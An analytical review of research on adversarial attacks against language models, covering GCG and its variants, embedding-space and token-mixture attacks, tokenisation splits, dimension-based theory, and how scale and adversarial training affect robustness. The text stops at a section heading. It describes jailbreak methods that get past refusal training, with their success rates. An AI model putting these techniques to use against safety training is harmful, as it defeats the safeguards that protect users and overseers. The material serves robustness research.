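The abstract and conference slides for *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* report opposite results. According to the abstract, which doesn't name the model tested, attacked texts have lower condition numbers than ordinary texts in a transformer's early layers. The abstract measures detection by AUC, the chance that the measure correctly tells a random attacked text from a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.72 for TextFooler, which swaps words for similar ones; 0.75 for DeepWordBug, which alters characters; and 0.59 for PWWS, which uses dictionary synonyms. The PWWS result was not statistically significant.

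The slides report higher condition numbers for attacked texts, but only near the end of the network. The model is BERT, fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. At layer 12, its last, the average condition number was 38.5 for texts that TextFooler had altered and 20.2 for ordinary ones. The AUCs were 0.907 for TextFooler, 0.859 for PWWS and 0.847 for DeepWordBug. There was almost no difference in layers 1 to 9, or in any tested layer of a BERT without the fine-tuning.

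Sapenov and Sapenov don't explain the reversal in the slides, which cover 1,000 examples per attack. If the p-values in the abstract (0.001, 0.001 and 0.29) come from an ordinary rank test, they correspond to only about 20 to 40 texts of each kind. The larger sample is more reliable, but chance seldom produces two p-values of 0.001, so the experiments probably also differed in some other way, such as the model or the method of calculating the condition number.

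Even the stronger result provides little evidence about chat models. It compares attacked and ordinary texts within one small classifier, so it can't show whether models with higher condition numbers are easier to attack. Sapenov and Sapenov suggest that all three attacks raise the condition number because they have to cross the boundary between positive and negative that fine-tuning created. If so, ordinary reviews near the boundary might have high condition numbers too. The slides describe the signal as independent of the classifier's confidence, but they don't compare attacked reviews with ordinary reviews classified with equally low confidence.

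### How exact does the gradient need to be?

High curvature is supposed to hamper GCG by making its gradient-based scores inaccurate. Ciosek and colleagues tested GCG with scores that were inaccurate for another reason. To avoid the backward pass, they used a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's hidden state, the vectors that one of its middle layers computes. For GCG on HarmBench, they fitted the formula to 16,640 examples based on GCG runs for 80 separate requests. The table gives success rates with the exact gradient, then with the predicted one.

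| Model | GCG | Embedding attack, 1 step | Embedding attack, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% / 4.4% | 12.6% / 6.8% | 35.6% / 3.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% / 19.4% | 18.6% / 15.4% | 49.3% / 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% / 50.9% | 24.5% / 11.6% | 72.1% / 18.7% |

GCG did about as well with the predicted gradient on all three models, but the ten-step embedding attack lost most of its successes. Because GCG checks the true loss before each swap, it needs only a rough ranking that puts some good tokens on its shortlist of 64 per position. The embedding attack has no such check, and Ciosek and colleagues suspect its errors compound from step to step.

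The predictions were rough. In a separate test of embedding attacks on Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine between the predicted and exact gradients was between 0.33 and 0.43. A very small step that follows the predicted gradient therefore lowers the loss by only about 33% to 43% as much as a step of the same length that follows the exact gradient.

If GCG tolerates errors of this size, moderate curvature may not hamper it much either. But the predictor's mistakes may be scattered across the vocabulary, leaving some good tokens on the list, whereas upward curvature systematically leads GCG to favour distant tokens that turn out badly. The predictor also learned to imitate the exact gradient, so it probably picks the wrong tokens wherever the gradient does. GCG's 5% on Qwen3-4B could therefore still be due to curvature.

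The result also doesn't show that GCG could work without gradients, because Ciosek and colleagues did not run it with randomly chosen candidates and the same check of the true loss. Geisler and colleagues' test of random swaps on Llama 3 suggests that GCG needs some guidance from the gradient, though not very exact guidance.

In one test, the predicted gradient outperformed the exact one. Ciosek and colleagues took a single step along the gradient itself rather than its signs. On Qwen2.5-3B, this succeeded on 6.1% of HarmBench requests with the exact gradient and 12.6% with the predicted one. A predictor fitted on the other benchmark, JailbreakBench, reached 20.7%, although its cosine similarity with the exact gradient was lower.

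Small, rapid variations in the loss could produce this result. The exact gradient follows these variations, while a formula fitted to thousands of examples averages out much of them and may keep the overall direction. However, the sign-based step on the same model worked better with the exact gradient, and Ciosek and colleagues had tuned the attack settings for the predicted gradient. The test did not measure curvature in these models, but it gives a reason to do so.

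### The missing comparison across language models

None of these studies correlates slope or curvature with attack success across many language models. Walter et al. and Chen et al. each compared three models, and neither group measured the slope or curvature of the loss with respect to the input.

Chen and colleagues' safety basin measurements show no clear relationship to published GCG results. The safety basin, the range of noise within which a model still refuses harmful requests, was much narrower in the Mistral model than in Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the results of Zou, Phan and colleagues, whose GCG attacks succeeded about twice as often on Mistral-7B as on Llama-3-8B before they added circuit breakers, but they tested earlier versions of the models. Beyer and colleagues' GCG runs on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 77% of the time with the recommended template, so its wide safety basin did not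 make it hard to attack.

Correlations from image models are a weak substitute for measurements on language models. Attacks on images usually stay within a small radius, where the slope at the starting point predicts fairly well what the attacker can achieve. A token search makes longer jumps, and how well the slope predicts their effect depends on the distances and directions between tokens.

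## How does the arrangement of token embeddings affect the search for real tokens?

A token search can use only the vectors in the model's embedding table. Llama 2's table holds 32,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and the vectors that lower an attacker's loss the most may be far from all of them. An attack that can use any vector can therefore succeed quickly against a model that resists a token search.

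### Projection error and tolerance

Suppose an embedding-space attack has found a successful vector $e^{*}$. The projection error is its distance from the nearest token:

$$d = \min_v \|e^{*} - E_v\|_2$$

The tolerance $\rho$ is how far the vector can move in any direction without the attack failing. The nearest token works if $d \le \rho$; otherwise, it works only if it lies in a favourable direction.

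In the "cat" example from the first section, the nearest token, "kennel", was 1.12 away and failed, so the tolerance was less than 1.12. "Basket" was farther away, at 1.80, but did raise the probability of "cat". A failed projection therefore doesn't show that the vocabulary lacks a useful token.

When the loss has a small slope, a successful vector can move farther before the attack fails. If the attack works until the loss has risen by $m$, and the slope is at most $K$, the vector can move at least $m/K$. The same formula gave the safe distance for a model that still refuses, so a small slope makes successful vectors harder to reach but easier to convert into tokens.

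### The deadlock experiment

The clearest measurements of this problem come from an attack that makes a model reason without end. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) placed one free vector before a maths problem and optimised it so that the model would write "Wait" or "But" after each finished sentence of its reasoning. Their main test model was R1-Llama, an 8B Llama model trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With the vector, R1-Llama ran to the 4,000-token limit on all 50 test problems, compared with 2% of them without it.

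When Zhang and colleagues replaced the optimised vector with its nearest token, the loss typically returned to its value before optimisation. They also tried other distance measures, including the angle between vectors, which ignores length, but none preserved the attack. A mismatch in length therefore can't be the whole explanation for why the attack fails.

To estimate the tolerance, they trained two successful vectors from different random seeds and tested points on the line between them:

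$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\, e_1 + \alpha\, e_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The loss was low and fairly stable near both ends of the line between the two vectors, so each vector could move a little without losing its effect. Zhang and colleagues infer that the vectors lie in one connected region of low loss, but low loss near the ends doesn't establish that. When they rounded each point on the line to its nearest token, the loss was high everywhere, including at the ends. Rounding therefore moved the vectors too far to keep their effect, at least in the directions of those tokens.

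The line may pass near only a few tokens, so the test provides little information about the rest of the vocabulary. For a single position, a researcher could try all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in a Llama 3 vocabulary. This would take about half as many evaluations as a default GCG run and would show whether any existing token has the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to widen the tolerance by adding Gaussian noise to the vector at every training step. The optimisation still converged with a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate, ten times the standard deviation of the numbers in the model's embedding table. In 4,096 dimensions, this noise has a length of about 12.8, compared with about 1.3 for a typical token vector. The attack still failed after rounding.

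A vector can still work after so much random noise is added, yet fail when it is rounded to the nearest token. This is partly because random noise spreads over all 4,096 dimensions, so its component along any particular direction is usually only about 0.2. Rounding, by contrast, can remove exactly the component that made the attack work.

The vector may also have grown longer during training. The model rescales vectors before its attention layers, so direction matters more than length, and noise changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. After noise of length 12.8 is added, a vector of length 30 has a cosine of about 0.92 with its original direction, while one of length 1.3 has a cosine of only 0.10. A longer vector would therefore tolerate more noise but also have a larger projection error, which would explain why training with noise didn't help. Growth was possible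 because 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 could move each coordinate by about 1, fifty times the typical size of a coordinate in the embedding table. Measuring the trained vector's length would show whether it grew.

Rounding the vector during training also failed. Zhang and colleagues moved it to the nearest token every 300 steps and continued training from there. Each rounding made the loss spike, and although the loss then fell again, later spikes were no smaller. Using ten vectors instead of one made the loss recover faster but did not remove the spikes.

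The researchers eventually wrote the vector into the embedding table, replacing the row for a rarely used token. All four reasoning models they tested then ran to the token limit on every problem. This shows that successful vectors exist for each model, but the method changes the model instead of searching over its existing tokens. The rounding tests used only R1-Llama, so they can't show whether projection error is larger in models that resist GCG.

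### Pulling free vectors towards the tokens

An attacker can also reduce the projection error by stopping the vectors from going so far. Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, added a penalty for distance from the average token embedding $\bar e$:

$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \|e_i - \bar e\|_2^2$$

After the optimisation, they replaced each vector with its nearest token.

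They chose this penalty because the coordinates of the average embedding are close to zero, which they took to mean that most tokens cluster around it. But tokens pointing in many different directions also average out to nearly zero, even if none is near the centre. If all tokens had length 1.3 and pointed in unrelated directions, each would be 1.3 from the average and about 1.8 from any other token.

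The penalty can still help when no token embeddings lie near the centre. If the embeddings all have length 1.3, a vector of length 10 has a projection error of at least 8.7, while a vector at the centre has an error of 1.3. The published free-vector attack can leave the region around the embeddings almost at once, because each step moves every coordinate by a fixed amount. A later paper by the same group lists this amount as 0.1, which gives a step of length 6.4 in 4,096 dimensions.

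Jacob Chacko and colleagues tested the penalty on two models with 200 requests. They counted an attack as successful if one judge flagged the answer and another gave it a harm score above 5. The penalty raised the success rate from 33% to 40.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 19.5% to 58.5% on Vicuna-7B. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable than Vicuna without the penalty but less vulnerable with it, so how an attack handles the gap between vectors and tokens can change which model appears more robust.

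For Llama 2, other details of the optimisation mattered more than the penalty. Even without its penalty, the new attack succeeded on 33% of requests, compared with 6% for the published free-vector attack when its vectors were rounded in the same way. The new attack also used a different optimiser, limited the size of the gradient and adjusted the learning rate as it ran.

### Staying on mixtures of tokens

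Another approach never lets the input leave the region between the tokens. In Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, each position holds a probability $p_v$ for every token $v$, and the model receives the weighted average $\sum_v p_v E_v$. One step multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on its gradient, then rescales them all to sum to 1:

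$$p_v \leftarrow \frac{p_v \exp(-\eta\, \partial L / \partial p_v)}{\sum_u p_u \exp(-\eta\, \partial L / \partial p_u)}$$

A mixture of token vectors can never be longer than the longest one, but an attack that works with the mixture can still fail after rounding. Suppose a position holds 51% "kennel" and 49% "basket". The model's input at that position is a point about halfway between them, where the attack may work, but rounding to the most probable token gives "kennel", which fails.

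Biswas and colleagues therefore added two terms to concentrate the probabilities, and the average probability of the leading token rose markedly. As printed, one of the terms rewards spreading the probabilities out, so the concentration probably comes from the other. After every step they also computed the loss of the rounded prompt and kept the best one, so a final mixture that rounds badly does no harm if an earlier one rounded well.

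The table gives success rates by the same two-judge criterion, for 200 requests per model.

| Model | Free vectors, rounded | Token mixtures | Free vectors with penalty, rounded | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6% | 20.5% | 38% | 13.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 19% | 31.5% | 63% | 25.5% |
| MPT-7B | 20.5% | 45.5% | 52% | 43% |
| Falcon-7B | 19.5% | 50.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 60% | 67% | 49.5% |

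The two papers share authors and report identical numbers for the older attacks, so the evidence comes from one laboratory. For the first paper, the group also ran GCG for 250 steps, half the default.

Llama 2 has the lowest attack success rate in every column and Mistral the highest. If projection error alone made Llama 2 resistant, methods that reduce this error should have closed the gap between Llama 2 and the other models. The gap with Mistral narrowed only in relative terms. Mistral's rate is five times Llama 2's for rounded free vectors and less than twice Llama 2's with the penalty, but the difference grew from 24 to 29 percentage points.

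Vicuna's ranking is less stable, as it is the second most vulnerable model under the penalised attack but the second most resistant under the other three methods. Perhaps Vicuna has many successful vectors that round well to real tokens only if they stay near the centre, but nobody has measured the projection errors that would confirm this.

### Length and direction in GCG's score

GCG avoids projection error because it always works with real tokens. It still depends on the arrangement of the table, because its score for replacing token $x$ with token $v$ is an inner product:

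$$g \cdot (E_v - E_x) = \|g\| \, \|E_v - E_x\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the move and the gradient. A token can score well because the move points almost straight down the slope, or because it is long. Doubling the length of a move doubles its score, although the prediction becomes less reliable with distance. Tokens with long embeddings benefit in particular, since they tend to be far from everything else.

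Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, measured how well the score ranks tokens. They optimised a single-token suffix and compared GCG's ranking of its 64 best candidates with the ranking by true loss. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the result was 0.044. Adding a penalty for distance raised it to 0.285:

$$g \cdot E_v + \lambda \|E_v - E_x\|_2$$

GCG's gradient may still be useful despite the first figure, which comes from comparing only tokens that the gradient had already picked from the whole vocabulary. A score can separate good tokens from bad ones overall without ordering the good ones correctly.

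*TAO-Attack* corrects for direction instead. It first keeps the tokens whose moves align best with the downhill direction, then samples from them with a preference for larger predicted improvements. In the "garden" example, the move to "kennel" has a cosine of 0.998 with the downhill direction and a length of 1.80, while the move to "basket" has a cosine of 0.984 and a length of 1.12. The direction rule still ranks "kennel" first because it doesn't penalize the longer move. Adding a distance penalty with $\lambda = 1.1$ ranks "basket" first, with a score of 0.13 against 0.18 for "kennel", where lower is better.

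The mathematical analysis in *TAO-Attack* accounts for distance by assuming an upper limit on curvature, $\kappa$, and subtracting $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\|E_v - E_x\|^2$ from the guaranteed improvement. But the selection rule has no such term, and its second step favours long moves. Faster-GCG does penalise distance, but in proportion to the distance rather than its square.

Li and colleagues later revised their paper and tested models released up to February 2026. The table shows their average harmfulness scores for three attacks, each allowed 64 candidates per step. The first number is for JailbreakBench and the second for AdvBench.

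| Model | GCG | Faster-GCG | TAO-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.2% / 49.7% | 66.0% / 55.2% | 68.9% / 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7% / 49.1% | 54.2% / 51.5% | 50.1% / 47.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80.6% / – | 81.4% / – | 83.6% / – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% / 45.9% | 67.1% / 49.6% | 56.6% / 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.9% / 68.9% | 78.7% / 79.8% | 74.5% / 77.9% |

Faster-GCG beat GCG in every comparison, but the size of the gain on a single model can vary with the set of requests. On Qwen3.5-4B, it was 0.8 points with one set and 10.9 with the other. TAO-Attack did worse than GCG on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B with JailbreakBench, but better on both models with AdvBench.

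Both attacks also contain changes unrelated to the embedding table. Faster-GCG tests highly ranked candidates more often and never tests the same suffix twice, while TAO-Attack uses a different loss. Li and colleagues tested the distance penalty separately only on Llama 2, where it raised the score from 59.2% to 66.0%. *TAO-Attack* reports a similar comparison, apparently also on Llama 2, in which first choosing candidates by direction raised the success rate from 55% to 65%. All the rates in that comparison are multiples of 5%, so the test may have used 20 requests, in which case the ten-point gain represents two requests.

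The best penalty strength, $\lambda$, probably differs between models. Rescaling the embedding table by $c$, as in the earlier example, doesn't affect GCG's inner product, but it makes the same $\lambda$ penalise distance $c$ times as strongly. Li and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on Llama 2, where 10 worked best and 30 did no better than no penalty, and used 10 for every model. Some of the smaller gains could therefore be due to a $\lambda$ that didn't suit the model.

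Checking more candidates exactly largely makes up for ranking them poorly. With 512 candidates per step on Llama 2, GCG's attack success rate was 65.5% and Faster-GCG's was 67.2%, so Faster-GCG's advantage shrank from 7.8 points to 1.7. An awkward arrangement of token embeddings seems to make GCG use more computation, but GCG can still find successful suffixes. If so, comparisons that use short GCG runs exaggerate how much the embedding table affects robustness.

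Other features of the attack can matter more than the scoring. When Li and colleagues doubled the suffix to 40 tokens and moved it in front of the request, the score on Qwen3-4B rose from 54.2% to 77.6%. Neither correction to the scoring had produced nearly as large an increase on any model.

### Do differences between embedding tables explain vulnerability?

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 both started from the same Llama 2 base model, so they share a vocabulary and began with identical embedding tables. Chat training may have shifted the rows, but it is unlikely to have rearranged them completely. Yet *TAO-Attack* reports that GCG succeeded on 98% of requests for Vicuna and 54% for Llama 2. Most of that gap must come from the rest of the model, which determines where the low-loss regions lie relative to the tokens. The projection error therefore also depends on more than the embedding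 table.

Vocabulary size doesn't explain the differences in Jacob Chacko and colleagues' results. The most and least resistant of the five models, Llama 2 and the Mistral model, have vocabularies of similar size, with 32,000 and about 33,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary gives the attacker more choices at each position, but it doesn't necessarily bring the tokens much closer together. For $N$ points spread evenly over $D$ dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/D}$. Quadrupling the vocabulary would shorten that distance by 7% if the tokens effectively occupied 20 dimensions, and by 0.03% if they occupied all 4,096.

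The usable vocabulary is also smaller than the embedding table. Li and colleagues allowed only printable ASCII characters, which rules out many more tokens in a multilingual vocabulary than in a mainly English one. Nearest-neighbour distances should therefore be calculated using only the tokens that the attack may use. Distances calculated over the full table could make a multilingual model look easier to search than it is.

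Rarely trained tokens might also matter because their effects could be unpredictable. In a model with separate input and output tables, a token's input vector receives a gradient only when the token appears in the training text. The vector of a very rare token may therefore stay close to its random starting value, and the model has had little chance to learn what it means. If these vectors are short, though, GCG's inner product will seldom rank them highly.

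Experiments on Llama 2 link the distance between tokens to GCG's success, and the penalty tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna do the same for the distance of free vectors from the centre of the embedding table. The studies do not relate the spread of lengths, clustering, rare tokens or vocabulary size to attack success across models, so their effects remain proposals.

### Training on varied tokenisations

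The arrangement of tokens also matters because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A tokenizer might turn "revolution" into a single token, but "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" spell the same word. Standard training uses only the tokenizer's usual split. Geh and colleagues showed in 2025 that an unusual split can get past a model's safety training without changing a letter of the request, as Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*.

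Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. They then searched for ways of splitting each question into tokens that would make the model choose a wrong answer. With ordinary fine-tuning, this attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. With fine-tuning on randomly chosen splits, accuracy fell only to 69.6%, and accuracy on normally split questions was about as high as with ordinary fine-tuning.

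Drawing uniformly from all splits of a token into a given number of pieces protected the model better than an existing method, which repeatedly divides a token into two smaller tokens. The existing method can't reach some splits. For example, it can't produce "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

Steger and colleagues explain the gain as smoothing of the embedding space: a model trained on one split becomes very sensitive to it, while varied training spreads that sensitivity out. They support this with an upper bound on how much an attack with at most $k$ token edits can change the output of a simplified one-layer model:

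$$\gamma \approx 1.4\, C \sqrt{k}\, \|W\|$$

Here $W$ is the embedding table and $C$ reflects the Lipschitz constant of the attention block. This version omits a factor very close to 1 for vectors with thousands of dimensions. No term represents the training method, so varied training could lower the bound only by changing the weights. The formula therefore doesn't by itself explain the gain.

Steger and colleagues provide more direct support by comparing the model's internal vectors for 50 alternative splits of each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens. After varied training, these vectors were closer together on average, which they read as a sign of smaller local Lipschitz constants. The measurement shows that the model treats different splits of a word alike, as it was trained to do. But a model can give nearly the same result for two token sequences even if its results change sharply at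 points between their embeddings.

Sensitivity to how text is split into tokens also depends partly on how the model uses its context. Without any training, Steger and colleagues gave a Llama model with eight billion parameters ten solved examples in the prompt. When the examples were split normally, splitting the question randomly lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 70.3%. When the examples were also split randomly, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 81.8%. The weights and embedding table were the same in both cases, so they alone can't explain the difference. On six other benchmarks, randomly split examples improved accuracy on randomly split questions by less than five points.

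Training on varied tokenisations might not protect against GCG, which changes the text instead of splitting it differently. Swapping "garden" for "basket" changes the meaning of the prompt, and a useful model has to respond to that. The training might even help an attacker, because if it makes the loss less erratic from token to token, GCG's gradient could become a better guide to which tokens to try.

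## Do width, size and architecture make a model easier to attack?

Models also differ in width, the number of coordinates in each vector. Llama 2's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, while those of very small models have a few hundred. Each extra coordinate gives an attacker another direction in which to change the vector, so wider models might be easier to attack. Wider models usually have more layers and parameters too, so the effect of width is hard to isolate.

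### Fort's dimension hypothesis

An image classifier may take in 3,072 numbers and choose among only ten labels. With so many directions to search and so few possible outputs, an attacker can usually find a small change that leads to a wrong label. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) proposed that this mismatch between the sizes of the input and output is a key reason for adversarial vulnerability. Language models are well suited to testing this idea because researchers can vary both how many input vectors the attacker controls and how many output tokens the attacker has to dictate.

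If the attacker controls the vectors at $a$ input positions, the hypothesis predicts that the longest output they can dictate, $t$ tokens, grows in proportion:

$$t = \kappa a$$

The attack multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one controlled vector can dictate. Fort derives it by counting bits. A vector has $d$ coordinates of $p$ bits each, so $a$ vectors hold $adp$ bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so $t$ tokens take $t \log_2 V$. If fixing one output bit uses up $\chi$ input bits, then $\chi t \log_2 V = adp$, and therefore

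$$\kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

Fort calls $\chi$ the attack resistance. Its value doesn't follow from the theory, but if $\chi$ is about the same in every model, $\kappa$ is proportional to width.

Pythia-70M, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, has 70 million parameters, with $d = 512$, $p = 16$ and $V$ of about 50,000, so $\log_2 V$ is about 15.6. If every input bit fixed one output bit, the $dp = 8{,}192$ bits in a single vector could determine 8,192 / 15.6 = 525 tokens. Fort measured about 24, which gives a $\chi$ of about 22.

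He used random tokens for both the prompt and the target, and optimised the vectors for 300 steps without limiting how far they could move. An attack succeeded only if the model's top choice matched the target at every position. The values of $\kappa$ come from the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from one model, Pythia-1.4B. In some runs, Fort let the attacker change only a random half, quarter or eighth of the coordinates. In others, a single perturbation had to produce a different target after each of up to eight prompts. For a fraction $f$ of the coordinates and $n$ prompts, the prediction becomes $t = \kappa f a / n$, and the results of 12 such set-ups lay close to that line. The weights were the same throughout, so differences in training can't explain the pattern.

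### Does control grow with width across models?

The comparison between models is less tidy.

| Model | Width $d$ | Multiplier $\kappa$ | Resistance $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
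| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

From the smallest Pythia model in the table to the largest, width grows fivefold and $\kappa$ grows 4.3-fold, roughly as predicted. But Pythia-2.8B gives the attacker less control than Pythia-1.4B, even though it is wider, and the three models with a width of 2,048 differ threefold in $\kappa$. Fort's abstract describes $\chi$ as "remarkably constant" between about 16 and 25, but Phi-1 falls outside that range at 49, as do Phi-1.5 and TinyStories-33M by smaller margins.

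In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment to study text compression. They trained one free vector until the model reproduced a given text from it, and recorded the longest text the model could reproduce with over 99% of its tokens correct. They also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text, in bits. The table shows their results for random words, and its last column gives the number of bits divided by the model's width.

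| Model | Width | Longest text (tokens) | Bits removed | Bits per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 65 | 501 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 72 | 630 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 139 | 1,108 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 316 | 2,265 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 460 | 3,383 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 792 | 4,541 | 1.11 |

Across the three Llama models, control is almost exactly proportional to width. The 8B model's vectors are a third wider than the 3B model's, and it removes a third more bits. Kuratov and colleagues mistakenly treat the two widths as equal, so they credit the 8B model's lead partly to its larger number of parameters.

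But width doesn't explain the gap between model families. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B are equally wide, yet a vector controls twice as many bits in the Llama model. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining lets a model use more of a vector's capacity. They also found, as Fort had, that Pythia-2.8B did worse than Pythia-1.4B, so that exception is probably not a fluke.

### Why width drops out for token attacks

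An attacker who can only choose tokens controls $\log_2 V$ bits per position instead of $dp$. Putting that into the formula gives

$$\kappa_{\text{token}} = \frac{\log_2 V}{\chi \log_2 V} = \frac{1}{\chi}$$

Neither width nor vocabulary size appears in the result. If $\chi$ is constant, a wider model should be easier to break with an embedding-space attack but no easier with GCG.

For Pythia-70M, the formula predicts that dictating one output token takes about 22 attack tokens. Fort tested this by trying every token in the vocabulary at each attack position in turn, and needed about 8 attack tokens per output token.

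According to the introduction to Fort's paper, the two kinds of attack are within a factor of two of each other after adjusting for their different numbers of input bits, but his table gives a factor of 2.6. Only the result for one-token targets is within a factor of two, with 11.7 attack tokens against a predicted 21.7. For targets of two and four tokens, the search needed 8.4 attack tokens per output token. Fort's average is close to 8.4, apparently because he gave the least certain measurements the most weight. Giving them the least weight, as is usual, would reduce the discrepancy to a factor of between 2.0 and 2.3.

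A better search would probably make the fit worse. Fort's search fixed each token before moving on to the next, so it may have missed shorter attacks that GCG, which can revisit every position, might find.

Even exact agreement between the prediction and the measurement would have been weak support. The value of $\chi$ is based on the assumption that all 16 bits of every coordinate matter, which Fort doubts. If only about 6 did, $\chi$ would be 8.3 and the prediction would match the measurement. Fort also ran the token search on only this model, so his results don't test whether token attacks are independent of width.

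### From dictating text to breaking refusals

Fort's task was much harder than a jailbreak because the attacker had to make the model produce a long string of random tokens, to each of which the model assigned a very low probability, whereas any answer that complies is enough for a jailbreak. The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and Fort did not test refusals.

An attack can require far less information than a single input vector can supply. For the request that Thompson and Sklar tested, making Llama-3-8B likely to open with "Sure" takes about 47 bits. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Kuratov and colleagues' single vector supplied about 4,500 bits, nearly a hundred times as many. It could also reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book, longer than many complete answers.

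By this estimate, even fairly narrow models give an unconstrained attacker far more control than a jailbreak requires. That fits Schwinn and Geisler's 100% success rate on all five of their models. The law can't explain why some models refuse for longer, because it doesn't include the number of steps an attack takes or the distance the vectors have to move.

The bounded attacks from Ciosek and colleagues don't suggest that greater width makes a model easier to attack either. Their ten-step attack succeeded most often on Qwen2.5-3B, the narrowest of the three models. It has 2,048 coordinates, compared with 2,560 for Qwen3-4B and 4,096 for Llama 2. Three models are too few to rule out an effect of width, but if there is one, other differences outweighed it.

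### Are larger models harder to break?

Tan and colleagues attributed falling GCG success rates to model size, although their three models came from different developers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared different sizes within the same model family, using ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

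Most of their tests used classifiers, because a wrong label is easier to count than a harmful answer. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned the model on a task such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. Three attacks added a suffix to the text: GCG, random tokens, and BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time without using gradients. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

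Larger models were only sometimes harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones resisted attacks somewhat better on film reviews and on judging which of two conversations was more harmless, but not on spam.

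Width grows 40-fold across these Pythia models, from 128 to 5,120 coordinates. GCG did not do steadily better on the larger models, which suggests that extra width doesn't make token attacks much easier. This agrees with the $1/\chi$ formula, although the larger models also have more layers and parameters, which may have hidden an effect of width.

The pattern was clearer for refusals. GCG's success rate on harmful requests to Qwen2.5's chat models fell steadily as model size increased. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from safety training. Before any attack, the smallest chat model refused only 56% of the requests, while the largest refused 98%. The smallest model may have been so close to complying with some of the requests it refused that almost any suffix could have changed its response.

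Size also affects how much computation an attack needs. Larger Pythia models took more GCG steps to reach a given success rate, whereas the Qwen2.5 models took similar numbers of steps whatever their size. Each step requires more computation on a larger model, so the total rose with size in both families. *Risk Under Pressure* also found this increase for Qwen2.5.

Models of equal width and depth can still differ enormously, as Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat do under GCG.

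### Scale and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the classifiers. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attack texts to a pool whether or not they had succeeded, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more. Models that started out more robust remained so, but the gap did not grow.

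The larger models were also more robust when the attack moved to a different part of the text. After training against suffixes, they kept most of their robustness when GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. When GCG inserted the tokens at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect any of the models. A test that always puts the attack in the same place could therefore make an adversarially trained model look safer than it is.

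Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. When they plotted attack computation against training computation on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, the attacker would only need to double their computation when the defender quadrupled theirs. With larger models, the whole curve moved in the defender's favour, and the researchers suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. That suggestion is an extrapolation from spam classifiers, and better attacks could move the curve back.

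### Fewer layers, same embedding table

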